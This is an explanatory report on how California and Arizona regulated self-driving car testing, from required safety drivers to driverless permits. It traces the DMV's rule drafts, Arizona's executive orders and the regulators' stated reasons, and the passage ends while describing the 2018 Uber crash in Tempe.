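# How rules for testing self-driving cars moved from required safety drivers to driverless permits, and why

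## What does a testing permit for self-driving cars allow?

A testing permit for self-driving cars allows a developer to run cars under computer control on public roads before the public can buy them or pay to ride in them. Its conditions cover who must sit in the car, which roads the car may use, how much insurance the developer must carry, what the developer must report, and when the government may stop the tests. Together, the permissions and conditions are called a permit regime.

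Nevada passed the first American law on self-driving cars in 2011, and California followed in 2012. Before that, companies tested without much oversight because legislators had not considered that a car might have no human driver, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* (2017). The early state laws assumed that someone would sit behind the wheel, and California's first testing rules, from 2014, required it. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), by the law professors Smith and Wansley, reports that by 2026 the leading American operator of robotaxis (taxis without human drivers) provided more than 400,000 trips a week.

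### The levels of automation

Engineers and regulators rate automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5, which the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) maintains as a technical standard. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department of Washington, D.C., summarizes the levels. At Level 0, the car gives only warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking. At Level 1, it can steer or control its speed. At Level 2, it can do both, but the human must watch the road constantly and remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the system drives. A person in a Level 3 car must take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over as long as it stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere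 in any conditions.

Most commercial services today run at Level 4, which covers cars with very different abilities. The domain of a Level 4 car could be a single city street on a sunny day, as the Eno Center for Transportation points out, or an area larger than a state in all weathers. When the car reaches the edge of its domain, or something breaks, it must bring itself to a stable stop, which regulators call a minimal risk condition.

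California's testing permits cover Levels 3 to 5. A Level 2 system doesn't need one, no matter how much of the steering it does, because the human is still legally the driver.

### From the closed track to paid rides

Smith and Wansley argue that it is hard to judge the safety of an automated driving system without watching it for a long time on real roads, because the critical question is how it handles situations that nobody anticipated. One answer is to grant permission in steps, each of which limits the harm that a bad system can do and produces data for deciding on the next. California's rules set out these steps in detail. The figures below come from the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, chiefly *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Earlier versions required less.

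Testing begins on a closed track or another controlled site, where the physical risk falls on the developer's own staff. The developer must simulate, as closely as practicable, every domain in which it intends to drive, and must reasonably conclude that driving in those domains is safe. No outside examiner has to confirm that conclusion.

The permit allows the car onto public roads with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who can take control immediately. The safety driver must work for the developer or on its behalf, have held a license for three years with a nearly clean driving record, and have completed the developer's training. The developer must show that it could pay $5 million in damages and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk of causing or worsening an injury. The DMV can check all this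 and may ask outside experts to read the safety case, but it does not give the car a driving test. Pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists share the risk with the safety driver without having been asked for their consent.

Testing without a safety driver requires an additional permit. To apply, the developer of an ordinary car must first have driven at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with safety drivers, throughout the domain where it plans to test without them. Ten cars, the number covered by the basic fee for testing with safety drivers, would finish in fifty days if each drove 100 miles a day. Driving 50,000 miles is enough to expose frequent faults but far too little to measure the rate of rare events such as fatal crashes.

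When nobody is in the driver's seat, safety depends on the car's ability to stop by itself and on remote operators, who monitor or assist it over a communication link. California DMV rules distinguish remote drivers, who can steer and brake, from remote assistants, who give the car advice or a new task while it keeps driving itself. The DMV can examine the remote operators' training, the delay on the link and the results from earlier test miles. The risk falls mainly on people outside the car, including police officers and firefighters who have no driver to talk to.

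Members of the public may ride in test cars if no one pays the developer for the trip. The California DMV has no separate permit for free rides. In its 2017 *Initial Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explained that it banned fares because cars on a testing permit should be out for testing, not for revenue. Free rides add passengers to the people put at risk by testing. These passengers choose to ride but have little means of judging the software.

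Paid rides and the sale or lease of self-driving cars to private owners count as deployment, which means use by the public rather than testing by the developer. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 test miles, this time without a safety driver if the service will have none. The developer gives the DMV its mileage and a year of reports on collisions, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic. The DMV approves the application if the tests satisfy it that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Testing permits last two years, while a deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. By this stage, paying passengers and everyone on the streets bear some of the risk, and their exposure grows as the fleet does.

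California's deployment permit lets cars drive themselves only within an approved domain, so it does not allow the last step, a service with no limits on place, hour or weather. The developer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. It must also apply to the DMV to amend the permit before it adds an area or a type of road, changes its hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Much of a robotaxi service's growth therefore happens through amendments to one company's permit, without changes to the published rules.

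### Who regulates the car, the driver and the ride

In the United States, manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, a system called self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets those standards under a 1966 statute, but no federal official approves the safety of a new model before it goes on sale. European governments, by contrast, check vehicles before they reach the market. NHTSA does much of its work after vehicles go on sale, when it investigates defects and seeks recalls, which for a self-driving car may mean a software update. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.

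Smith and Wansley note that NHTSA has never set a standard for how well an automated system must drive. A company that installs such a system in a car that already meets the federal standards can generally certify the modified car itself. Only certain unconventional designs, such as a car without manual controls, may need an exemption.

States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law. Treating drivers and vehicles separately made sense before software could drive. Such software is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, and Buckley and colleagues warn that this overlap can leave gaps in oversight.

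Analysts disagree about how far a state may go. The Eno Center for Transportation said in 2017 that a state cannot place stringent requirements on sensors, software or hardware, and can only decide when, where and how the cars run. Smith and Wansley read California's powers more broadly, because the state's statute tells the DMV to adopt any "testing, equipment, and performance standards" that it finds necessary for safety. (Smith advises the State of California.) The 2026 rules fall between these readings, because they require evidence about the software, including what the DMV calls "artificial intelligence safety", but don't prescribe how to build the software.

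California splits the power again, between two agencies. The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. Passenger-service rules grew out of the regulation of taxis and of ride-hailing companies such as Uber. Taxi regulation has traditionally covered matters like fares and the duty to serve every neighborhood. A DMV permit doesn't replace any other license, so a robotaxi company needs approval from both agencies, and either agency can change its rules without the other doing the same. When the DMV rewrote its rules in 2026, the CPUC's requirements stayed as they were, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

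Cities have less say. Before deployment, a company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, during what hours, and when it will start, but the DMV's rules do not require their agreement for a permit.

### What counts as loosening

A government can loosen one part of a permit system while tightening another. California did both on April 28, 2026, when it opened its permit system to driverless heavy trucks and gave every developer new duties, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table separates five ways a permit system can be loosened.

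| Dimension | A looser rule would | California's change in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the car | let the safety driver leave, or leave sooner | opened the path to driverless operation to vehicles over 10,000 pounds |
| Proof required | ask for less testing, or accept the company's word | added minimum test mileages and a safety case |
| Area and hours | allow more roads, weather or times of day | confined heavy trucks to specified routes |
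| Reporting | ask for less data, or publish less | added system failures, stranded cars and hard braking |
| Power to suspend | narrow the grounds or slow the procedure | let the DMV cut a fleet, shrink its area or put a safety driver back |

California's revised rules let the DMV restrict a permit, which gives it options short of a full suspension. But the same revision changed one of the grounds for immediately suspending a deployment permit. The old text applied when vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". The new text requires an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish, which is arguably a harder test to meet.

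A company's reporting duties can also shrink without any change in the rules, when it moves from a testing permit to a deployment permit. California long required companies with testing permits to report mileage, collisions and disengagements, which occur when someone switches off self-driving mode because of a failure or a safety concern. Before the 2026 revision took effect, Smith and Wansley complained that once a company had a deployment permit and began to serve the public, it did not have to report its miles or crashes to the DMV.

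### Four explanations and how to test them

This history covers four possible explanations for why governments allowed testing without a safety driver. Each predicts something different about the documents and the order of events.

If safety evidence drove the change, regulators should have had crash and mileage figures before they rewrote a rule, they should have relied on those figures, and bad figures should have delayed or stopped the change. A statement that the technology has improved is weaker support. When the California DMV proposed driverless permits in March 2017, it explained that manufacturers had developed systems "capable of operating without the presence of a driver". That explanation doesn't establish how safely the cars drove.

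If lobbying shapes a rule, its text should move towards what companies asked for between the draft and the final version. For example, the March draft from the same year made manufacturers accept "any and all responsibility" for collisions to the extent that their driverless car was at fault. After manufacturers and technology firms attacked the draft as too burdensome, the October revision made them assume liability where the autonomous technology caused the collision and was at fault, the Eno Center for Transportation reports. One such edit does not establish regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Privacy advocates, consumer advocates and local transport agencies, as well as companies, took part in the hearing on the latest rules, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Showing influence requires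 matching each change to the party that wanted it and considering whether that party simply had a good argument.

If competition between governments shaped the rules, officials should have mentioned rival states or acted soon after a company left or threatened to leave. California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona in driverless trucking before it opened its own roads to heavy driverless trucks, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* in the trade publication CCJ. That timing is consistent with competition, but a journalist's observation doesn't prove why officials acted. Policy diffusion, the spread of rules from one government to another, can also happen through learning or imitation. The Eno Center for Transportation found that a handful of states had copied California's law nearly word for word.

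The fourth possibility is that driverless permits were part of the plan when the original law was passed, and the safety driver was always a temporary condition. California's 2012 statute gives this some support, since it called for rules for cars with or without a driver inside. Such a plan would explain why the rules moved toward driverless permits much better than it would explain when the permits came or what they required, since a legislature can expect driverless cars and still leave open how much proof to demand.

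All four explanations can be partly true, even of a single decision. While drafting its 2017 proposal, the California DMV considered requiring every developer to pass a driving test run by an independent third party. It held two workshops, received numerous comments on how difficult such tests would be, and dropped the idea because it could not write pass-or-fail criteria for all testers to use. This could be read as a result of lobbying, since a demand for outside proof disappeared after objections. The DMV said the test would have given inconsistent results and so would not have shown which cars were safe. Choosing between these readings requires knowing who made the comments and what other proof of safety the DMV had when it dropped the test.

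## How did California come to allow cars without a driver in 2018?

California's legislature allowed for driverless cars in 2012, more than five years before the state's DMV did. Senate Bill 1298 ordered the DMV to adopt rules for the safe operation of self-driving cars on public roads "with or without" a driver inside. The law defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, when that seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. The DMV cited that definition in the *Final Statement of Reasons* that accompanied its finished rules in 2018, in reply to a commenter who wanted manual controls in every car. For tests, the law required a person in the driver's seat who watched over the car and could take control immediately, but it left the DMV to write the conditions for cars with nobody inside.

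The legislature also set other conditions, including that a developer must be able to pay $5 million in damages. Before the public can use a developer's cars, the cars must store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and any car in which nobody can take control must be able to bring itself to a complete stop. The legislature let the DMV decide how much proof of safety to require, but the agency had to approve cars for public use once a company's testing satisfied it that they were safe.

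The DMV wrote the rules for testing first, then the rules for public use. The testing rules took effect on September 16, 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations, and repeated the law's requirement for a safety driver in every test car. The DMV published five versions of the rules for public use between December 2015 and November 2017, and during that process expanded them to cover testing without a safety driver.

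The table compares five requirements across these versions. The December 2015 draft mainly covered public use, while the other rows describe the conditions for testing. The $5 million requirement applied throughout.

| Version | Driver | Outside test | Liability | Local authorities | Reports to the DMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force from September 2014 | Safety driver in every car | None | No special provision | No notice required | Collisions within 10 days, disengagements yearly |
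| Draft, December 2015 | Licensed driver, watching at all times | Driving test by an independent organization | Driver answers for traffic violations | No role in the DMV's summary | Monthly, on safety, performance and use |
| Draft, September 2016 | None needed at Levels 4 and 5 | None; developer certifies its own cars | No provision in the DMV's summary | Must pass an ordinance or resolution before driverless tests | Collisions and unplanned disengagements |
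| Proposal, March 2017 | Remote operator may replace safety driver | None | Developer accepts liability for at-fault collisions | Notice and coordination | More detail on each disengagement |
| Revision, October 2017 | Same | None | Only where the self-driving technology caused the collision | Written notice | Standard yearly form with less detail |
| Final rules, 2018 | Same | None | Provision deleted | Written notice | Same as October 2017 |

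### The driving test in the December 2015 draft

The California DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015) described the first draft of the rules, which would have let the public use self-driving cars. Each car would need a licensed driver with a special DMV certificate, who would monitor it constantly and be responsible for any traffic violation. Companies would get three-year permits, under which they could lease cars to the public but not sell them, and would report to the DMV every month.

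The DMV left driverless cars out of the draft because it wanted companies to gain more experience testing them on public roads before the public used them. But the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2015), the exact wording of the proposed rule, excluded from both testing and deployment any cars capable of running without an operator inside. Read literally, the draft would have stopped companies from gaining that experience in California. The agency promised to deal with such cars in later rules.

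The draft also contained the only driving test by an outside organization that the DMV proposed in these years. The developer would choose the tester, but neither could hold a financial interest in the other, they could not share an owner, and the tester could not have helped design the technology. The developer would first give the tester data from its own tests, including miles and hours driven, collisions, and the occasions when the system could not complete its driving task. It would have to list the final version's failures separately from those during development, so that the tester could see how the version meant for the public performed.

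From then on, the developer could change the system only to fix faults that the tester found. The tester would drive the car on California's public roads, in the range of traffic, light and weather it would meet in service, and test the most dangerous situations elsewhere. The test would end at once if the car made a "critical driving error", which the DMV defined as a dangerous maneuver, such as one that forced the person at the wheel to take over in an emergency or made a pedestrian get out of the way. After a failure, the developer would correct the fault and the tester would repeat the whole test, including the maneuvers the car had already passed.

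The tester would then report to the DMV under penalty of perjury and keep its videos for three years in case the agency asked for them. A developer would need a revised test report to later add a new kind of area or a new driving skill, or to lift a restriction on weather or time of day.

Such a test would have given the DMV evidence from someone other than the developer. But the developer would have chosen the tester, so testing organizations might have competed for business by being lenient, even if they shared no ownership with the developer. A demonstration drive would also have been too short to measure the rate of rare, serious crashes, though it could have identified a car that drove badly in ordinary traffic.

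### September 2016: a path without a driver

The DMV held two workshops on the draft in early 2016, and Google campaigned against it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, organized an expert review of the list of driving skills the test would cover. The DMV changed its position on both the driver and the test in its next draft, published on September 30.

Under the new draft, only a Level 3 car needed a licensed driver. Developers could test Level 4 and 5 cars with nobody inside and later offer them to the public. The California DMV argued in its *Invitation to Pre-Notice Public Discussions on Proposed Regulations* (2016) that tests on real roads were critical for finding out whether driverless cars obeyed traffic law and dealt safely with police and other road users. In 2015 the agency had cited the lack of such experience as a reason to keep these cars from the public,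 but it now cited the need for that experience as a reason to allow road tests.

The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2016) dropped the outside test. Developers would instead certify that they followed guidance for automated vehicles that NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, had published ten days earlier. They would also send the DMV a copy of a letter to NHTSA explaining, under 15 headings, how they met the guidance. Both duties would also apply to companies that still used safety drivers. But NHTSA had not decided how it would receive these letters, and it still had not six months later.

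In other respects the September draft was stricter than any later version. Before testing without a driver, a developer would have needed a local ordinance or resolution specifying where and under what conditions the cars could drive. A city council could have kept driverless cars off its streets by not passing one. Companies would also have had to give police a car's sensor data within 24 hours of a request. To move from driverless tests to public use, a company would have needed at least one annual report of unplanned disengagements and had to certify that it had found and resolved the cause of each.

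### The DMV's reasons in March 2017

The California DMV formally proposed rules for driverless cars on March 10, 2017, three months after Uber moved its test cars from San Francisco to Arizona and Michigan passed a law allowing driverless cars. The DMV had to tell the public what alternatives it had considered, which included a ban on testing cars without a driver. It said it rejected the ban because of "the rapid advancement in the development of autonomous technology" and a desire to begin testing vehicles that could give people more ways to travel.

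Neither reason is evidence that the cars were safe. Rapid progress is not a measure of how often a car will crash, and a government could want testing to begin whatever the crash figures were. Developers had been sending the DMV collision reports since 2014, along with disengagement reports for 2015 and 2016, and the DMV published both on its website. But it cited no rate or total from them when it explained why it had decided against a ban.

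If the DMV had required evidence from driverless tests before allowing any, no company could have started them. But developers could have supplied evidence from tests of the same cars with safety drivers on board. One commenter asked for a disengagement report covering at least a year of such tests.

The California DMV rejected the proposal because it considered a year an arbitrary measure. One company might drive a few miles in that time and another hundreds of thousands, so their reports would not show which was safer. That objection to counting in years was sound, but a minimum number of miles would have answered it, and the agency adopted one in 2026. The DMV also held this proposal to a stricter standard than its own September draft, which had relied on a single annual report for the later move from driverless testing to public use.

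The second rejected alternative was the outside driving test. The DMV said it could not write pass-or-fail criteria for every tester to use, and this objection had merit. Under the 2015 draft, a car would fail if it made a critical driving error, but each tester would judge which maneuvers were dangerous, and the testers would have driven on different roads in different traffic. Two testers could therefore have reached opposite verdicts on the same car. The DMV does not seem to have dropped the idea lightly, since it had begun asking in July 2014 which organizations might be willing to review the safety of self-driving cars.

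The DMV's decision not to replace it with another outside check is harder to understand. The DMV could have written one set of track exercises for all testers, or appointed a single tester for all companies. When commenters asked for performance benchmarks and a third party to confirm that cars met them, the DMV answered that the commenters had not explained how to set the benchmarks or who could do the checking. It added that setting benchmarks would mean taking over NHTSA's role. But NHTSA had no benchmarks for automated driving either, as the DMV had noted in March. The DMV's answer left each developer to decide how well its cars must drive. The difficulty of designing a fair test justified caution about the test, but it was not evidence of whether the cars would have passed.

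### What the DMV deleted in October and November 2017

The March proposal drew 86 written comments, and 28 people spoke at a hearing in Sacramento in April. They included car makers, technology companies, insurers, city transport departments and consumer groups. The DMV revised the text on October 10 and again on November 30, and made most of the late deletions in these two revisions.

By March, the California DMV had replaced the local vote in the September draft with a duty for companies to notify local authorities and coordinate the tests with them. Companies complained that they would have to coordinate with hundreds of local governments. Others pointed out that the DMV had not said what coordination meant or whom to contact. In October, the DMV removed the duty to coordinate but kept the notice, which had to be in writing and list the roads, start date, days and times, number and type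 of cars, and a contact person. Cities would get more exact information than under the March text, but no say over the tests.

Los Angeles, San Francisco and other cities wanted more. When commenters asked for local consent, the California DMV replied that Senate Bill 1298 gave the decision to the DMV, and later that the law provided no authority for a local approval process. A year earlier, the DMV had proposed such a process under the same law. Its lawyers may have since concluded that the earlier draft exceeded the DMV's authority, but the DMV did not mention that draft in its replies.

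The March clause made developers accept liability when their driverless test car was at fault. The California DMV justified it by noting that many manufacturers had said they should be responsible if their technology caused an accident. The October revision narrowed that clause and added a condition to a separate section on cars in public use. Under that condition, the manufacturer would be responsible only if the owner had followed its specifications when maintaining the car and making any changes that affected the technology.

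On November 30 the DMV deleted both provisions. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV said that many commenters had recommended this because existing law already had well-established principles for deciding who was at fault and who should pay. These commenters included Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google's project, and Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people. The lawyers' group feared that the narrowed wording would suggest that a manufacturer's liability was limited, and it called the maintenance condition a dangerous loophole. Uber asked the DMV to clarify the clause for test cars, and an association of insurers wanted the broader March wording back.

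The deletion is therefore poor evidence that the industry simply won, since by November some of its usual opponents preferred no clause to the one on offer. The October narrowing is still consistent with an industry victory. The deletion also did not free developers from liability. Squire Patton Boggs' client note *Driverless Vehicles Soon to Be a Reality on California's Roads* (2018) reported that the DMV had removed the requirement holding a manufacturer liable when its technology was at fault. That is accurate about the DMV's rules, but an injured person could still sue under California's ordinary law, and the developer still had to show that it could pay $5 million. Developers no longer had to sign a promise in advance that might have made such a case easier to win.

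In September 2017 NHTSA replaced its guidance and announced that it would neither require companies to submit safety assessments nor approve them. Within weeks, the California DMV followed by requiring a developer to send it a copy of its safety assessment only if it had published one. San Francisco's transport officials urged the state to use its own authority to require the assessment before public use. The DMV replied by describing the federal policy, but did not suggest that the policy prevented a state from asking for more.

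The March proposal would have made companies say whether each disengagement was related to safety or part of a planned test, and what kind of incident the safety driver had prevented by taking over. The DMV dropped both items in October. It said that companies did not have to report planned disengagements, and it accepted the complaint that describing a prevented incident required speculation. It also stopped asking how long the driver took to regain control after a warning. The Berkeley researchers had advised that this time was hard to measure and did not indicate safety.

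The DMV kept requiring the annual report, though General Motors questioned its value and a group of business associations wanted it to end by 2018. The agency also tightened a few rules in October. A developer had to certify that its driverless cars met the description of Level 4 or 5, keep a remote operator available to police whenever a car was running, and file a revised application before sending cars to a new area or onto a new type of road.

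The legislature shortened the timetable while the DMV was editing its draft rules. Senate Bill 145, which the governor signed on October 12, 2017, removed a 180-day delay from the approval of cars for public use. It also replaced a 120-day wait before new rules took effect with 30 days' public notice. The DMV submitted its final text on January 11, 2018, and the Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state agencies' rules, approved it on February 26. The DMV posted the notice on March 2 and could begin approving driverless applications on April 2.

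### What a driverless applicant had to submit

The application was a three-page form with attachments. The $3,600 fee covered up to ten cars. The California DMV had said it would review and verify every component of the form before issuing a permit. For most components, this could only mean checking that the developer had supplied a document or signed a statement.

The $5 million requirement was one of the few that the DMV could check using evidence from someone other than the developer. A developer could show an insurance policy, a bond or a certificate of self-insurance, and for the certificate the DMV examined the developer's audited accounts. But even this check may not have been thorough. One commenter reported that lawyers had read the policies of two companies with testing permits and found no wording that covered self-driving test cars. The DMV responded by restating the legal requirement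 and did not say whether it had looked at the policies.

Cars without a steering wheel or pedals were subject to another outside check. If such a car did not meet federal standards, the developer had to show that NHTSA had exempted it. For an ordinary car, the developer certified compliance itself.

Several attachments gave the DMV something to read and question:

- **The operational design domain.** The developer described the domain of its cars, and the DMV could later hold the company to this description, because driving outside it was a ground for suspending a driverless permit.
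- **The police interaction plan.** Officers and firefighters needed to know how to reach the remote operator, find the registration and insurance papers, make sure that the car was no longer driving itself, and move it off the road. The DMV drew up the list of contents with law enforcement agencies. A company had to review the plan at least once a year and send it to the California Highway Patrol within ten days of getting its permit.
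- **Remote operator training.** The developer supplied a course outline that covered the system under test and the emergencies that could arise. In March the DMV had wanted remote operators to complete the same training as safety drivers. It changed this in October to training sufficient for their duties, because some of the lessons for a person behind a wheel did not apply to them.
- **Monitoring.** The developer described how it would watch over the cars through the communication link. The DMV left the choice of technology to the company, and set no limit on how many cars one operator could supervise or how long a signal could take.

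The remaining items were declarations, signed under penalty of perjury. The developer certified that the link existed and let passengers talk with the remote operator, that its operators had finished their training, that local authorities had received their notice, and that the cars could run without a driver. It also had to have tested the cars under controlled conditions and reasonably concluded that they were safe for the roads where it planned to drive. The perjury penalty discourages lying but does little to stop a developer from honestly overestimating its cars.

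The California DMV relied on these signatures when a commenter objected that the rules did not require anyone to show that the technology was reasonably safe before testing it without a driver. In reply, it pointed first to the developer's certification that its cars could operate with nobody inside. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that the DMV had not set a numerical standard for "safe" and had left the judgment to manufacturers without independent review. The DMV did not respond to this complaint. The group's letter arrived during the October comment round, when state law required the DMV to respond only to comments on text it had changed, and it had not changed that passage.

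A company with a complete application did not have to log a minimum mileage, stay under a set crash rate or pass a driving test before running cars without a driver. The strongest checks applied once the cars were on the road. A company had to report collisions within ten days and disengagements once a year, and the DMV could suspend its permit immediately if public safety required it. Some commenters wanted every collision to trigger a suspension until investigators had found the cause. The DMV refused because other road users would be to blame for some of the collisions, and it kept the power to decide case by case.

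## Why did Arizona require no permit, and what did the 2018 death change?

While the California DMV was drafting its rules, Arizona let companies test self-driving cars under its existing traffic laws. Bills on the subject had failed in the state legislature in 2012 and 2013, according to slides from the Arizona Department of Transportation (2025), so no statute required an agency to write rules or issue permits. Governor Doug Ducey set the policy in Executive Order 2015-09, signed on August 25, 2015.

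### What the 2015 order required

The order directed state agencies to take "any necessary steps to support" the testing and operation of self-driving cars on public roads, and it encouraged pilot programs at universities. It set few conditions. The person who monitored and operated a car had to hold a driver's license and be employed or authorized by the developer, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The law firm Snell & Wilmer also lists accident insurance among the requirements.

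Companies did not have to apply to anyone before testing self-driving cars in Arizona. The state's transport department advertised this in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016), which said that there were "no special permits or licensing required" and that a self-driving car needed the same registration as any other. According to the Phoenix television station 12 News, companies also did not have to report their test drives, safety or performance to the state.

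Officials and outside readers disagreed about whether the order required a person inside the car. A month after Ducey signed it, the journalist Mark Harris quoted it in *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public* as allowing pilot programs "regardless of whether the operator is physically present in the vehicle" or giving directions remotely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, read the order the same way in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But one of Ducey's advisers and the governor's office both contradicted the wording that Harris quoted. The adviser said in 2017 that every car on a public road needed someone inside who could take over, and the office said in 2018 that the order had required an operator behind the wheel.

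### The state's reasons

The adviser was Matthew Clark, who handled transport policy for Ducey and chaired the state's committee on self-driving cars. On September 27, 2017, he told a Canadian Senate committee that Arizona's approach followed three principles: getting rid of burdensome regulations, keeping the state open for business, and embracing new technology (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2017).

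Clark argued that self-driving cars could make roads safer because human error causes about 95 percent of crashes and a computer would not drive drunk or drowsy. He said crashes had killed 962 people in Arizona in 2016. He also expected the cars to bring economic development and to help people who could not drive, such as blind people and some of the elderly.

However, a prototype that never gets drunk can still make mistakes that a sober person would not. Clark had little evidence about the cars themselves. He had taken several test rides, including one with Waymo at rush hour, when the car calculated that speeding up through a yellow light was safer than stopping. He also knew of two crashes, and said that the human driver of the other vehicle was at fault in both. The state did not ask companies for their mileage, so it could not calculate a crash rate.

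Clark's case for waiting was stronger. He argued that the technology was in its infancy and that governments should not rush to overregulate it. The California DMV's failure to write a workable driving test suggests that he had a point about performance standards. But Arizona could have required companies to report miles and crashes without deciding how well a car must drive, and the reports would have helped it decide later. Clark told the senators that people in the industry expected the technology to cause a crash at some point, and that the state was still considering how to deal with one.

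### The oversight committee

The 2015 order also created the Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee. Ducey named its members almost seven months later, in March 2016, according to Sonoran News' *Governor Doug Ducey appoints Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee* (2016). The members came from the governor's office, the University of Arizona, and the state departments of transportation, public safety and insurance.

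Despite its name, the oversight committee's job was to promote tests by advising public agencies on "how best to advance" them, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*. Kevin Biesty, a member, said the committee was also looking to remove regulations that could get in the way, Fronteras Desk's *Arizona Self-Driving Cars Oversight Committee Aims To Get Ahead Of Technology* reported.

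The Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee first met on August 15, 2016, four months after Waymo began testing around Phoenix. The meeting lasted 42 minutes, according to the committee's *Minutes* (2016). The members introduced themselves, Biesty went through the executive order, and the director of the transport department gave a presentation called "Autonomous Vehicles 101". Four members of the public spoke: two offered their help, one was worried about hacking, and one offered a briefing on Google. The committee agreed to meet again in October and possibly visit a Google site. The minutes record no test results or recommendations.

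Sources differ on whether the committee met in October 2016. 12 News called the August meeting the only one, and the transport department's page lists no other. ABC15 reported in *Governor's Office* (2018) that the committee did meet in October but took no minutes. The governor's office said that members used a second meeting to review new federal guidelines, and that the committee had fulfilled the purpose for which Ducey set it up.

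By either count, the committee held no formal meetings in 2017 or in 2018 before the fatal crash. Clark nevertheless told the Canadian senators in September 2017 that its work included constantly revisiting the executive order. The transport department told ABC15 that members had kept talking informally.

### Uber leaves California

In December 2016, Uber was running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a California testing permit. It refused to apply for one, and the DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, according to an article on TechYes. With a permit, Uber would have had to follow the DMV's reporting rules.

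Uber moved its self-driving cars to Arizona within days. A truck carried three of its Volvos to the state capitol, where Governor Ducey told reporters that "Arizona does want Uber", according to 12 News. Uber had already emailed his office in August to say it was about to start tests in the state with safety drivers. After the move, it let residents of Tempe, a city next to Phoenix, hail the cars through its app, with two engineers in the front seats of each car.

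In September and October 2017, Uber cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. Until then, one person had watched the road while the other recorded how the car behaved. Uber gave the safety driver both jobs after it installed a tablet that made notes easier to enter, and told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Arizona had no rule requiring Uber to report or justify the change. California's rules also allowed a single safety driver, so a California permit would not by itself have kept the second person in the car.

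### The order of March 1, 2018

Ducey issued a second order, 2018-04, on March 1, 2018. A developer could now run cars with nobody inside if it sent the transport department a written statement. In it, the developer acknowledged that the cars:

- met federal safety standards or had an exemption from them
- would reach a minimal risk condition if the system failed
- could obey traffic laws, with the company liable to be cited if they did not
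- met the state's registration, licensing and insurance requirements

Companies could test for up to 60 days before filing the statement. The NTSB found that the department had no process for checking whether it was true. The order also told the state police to write a protocol for dealing with driverless cars. For cars with a person inside, the order required only that developers follow existing laws and regulations.

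In Fronteras Desk's *Gov. Ducey Sets New Rules Of The Road For Autonomous Vehicles*, Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, explained the timing of the new rules. He said that only one or two companies had been very active in 2015, that many more had contacted the state over the previous year, and that the technology had advanced considerably. The governor's staff also cited the federal guidelines of September 2017. None of these reasons was evidence of safety, and neither were the reasons the California DMV gave a year earlier.

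Reporters disagreed about whether the change made Arizona's rules stricter. Phoenix New Times wrote in the headline of *New Rules* that Arizona would no longer be "the Wild West" for testing, and the Arizona Daily Star wrote of new safety requirements. But Randazzo of the Arizona Republic wrote in *Self-driving cars allowed on Arizona roads without human behind the wheel* that Ducey had acted to keep Arizona the most permissive state.

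The two accounts depend on different readings of the 2015 order. If that order required someone in the car, as the governor's office maintained, the new one replaced the most important safeguard with a written statement. If it already allowed remote operators, the new order added conditions to something that was legal. The evidence favors the second reading, because Randazzo reported that Waymo was already running cars with nobody behind the wheel when Ducey signed the new order.

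The 2015 order required someone, inside the car or elsewhere, who could direct it if necessary. The NTSB does not list a remote operator among what developers had to acknowledge in 2018. So the 2018 order required slightly more proof but less human supervision, and it left Arizona without regular reports from companies.

The new conditions did not apply to Uber, because its cars always had a person inside. Uber never sent Arizona a statement or an application.

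### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on March 18, 2018, seventeen days after Ducey signed the order, one of Uber's Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about the 45 mph limit, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB investigated the crash for twenty months.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's training for safety drivers covered jaywalkers.

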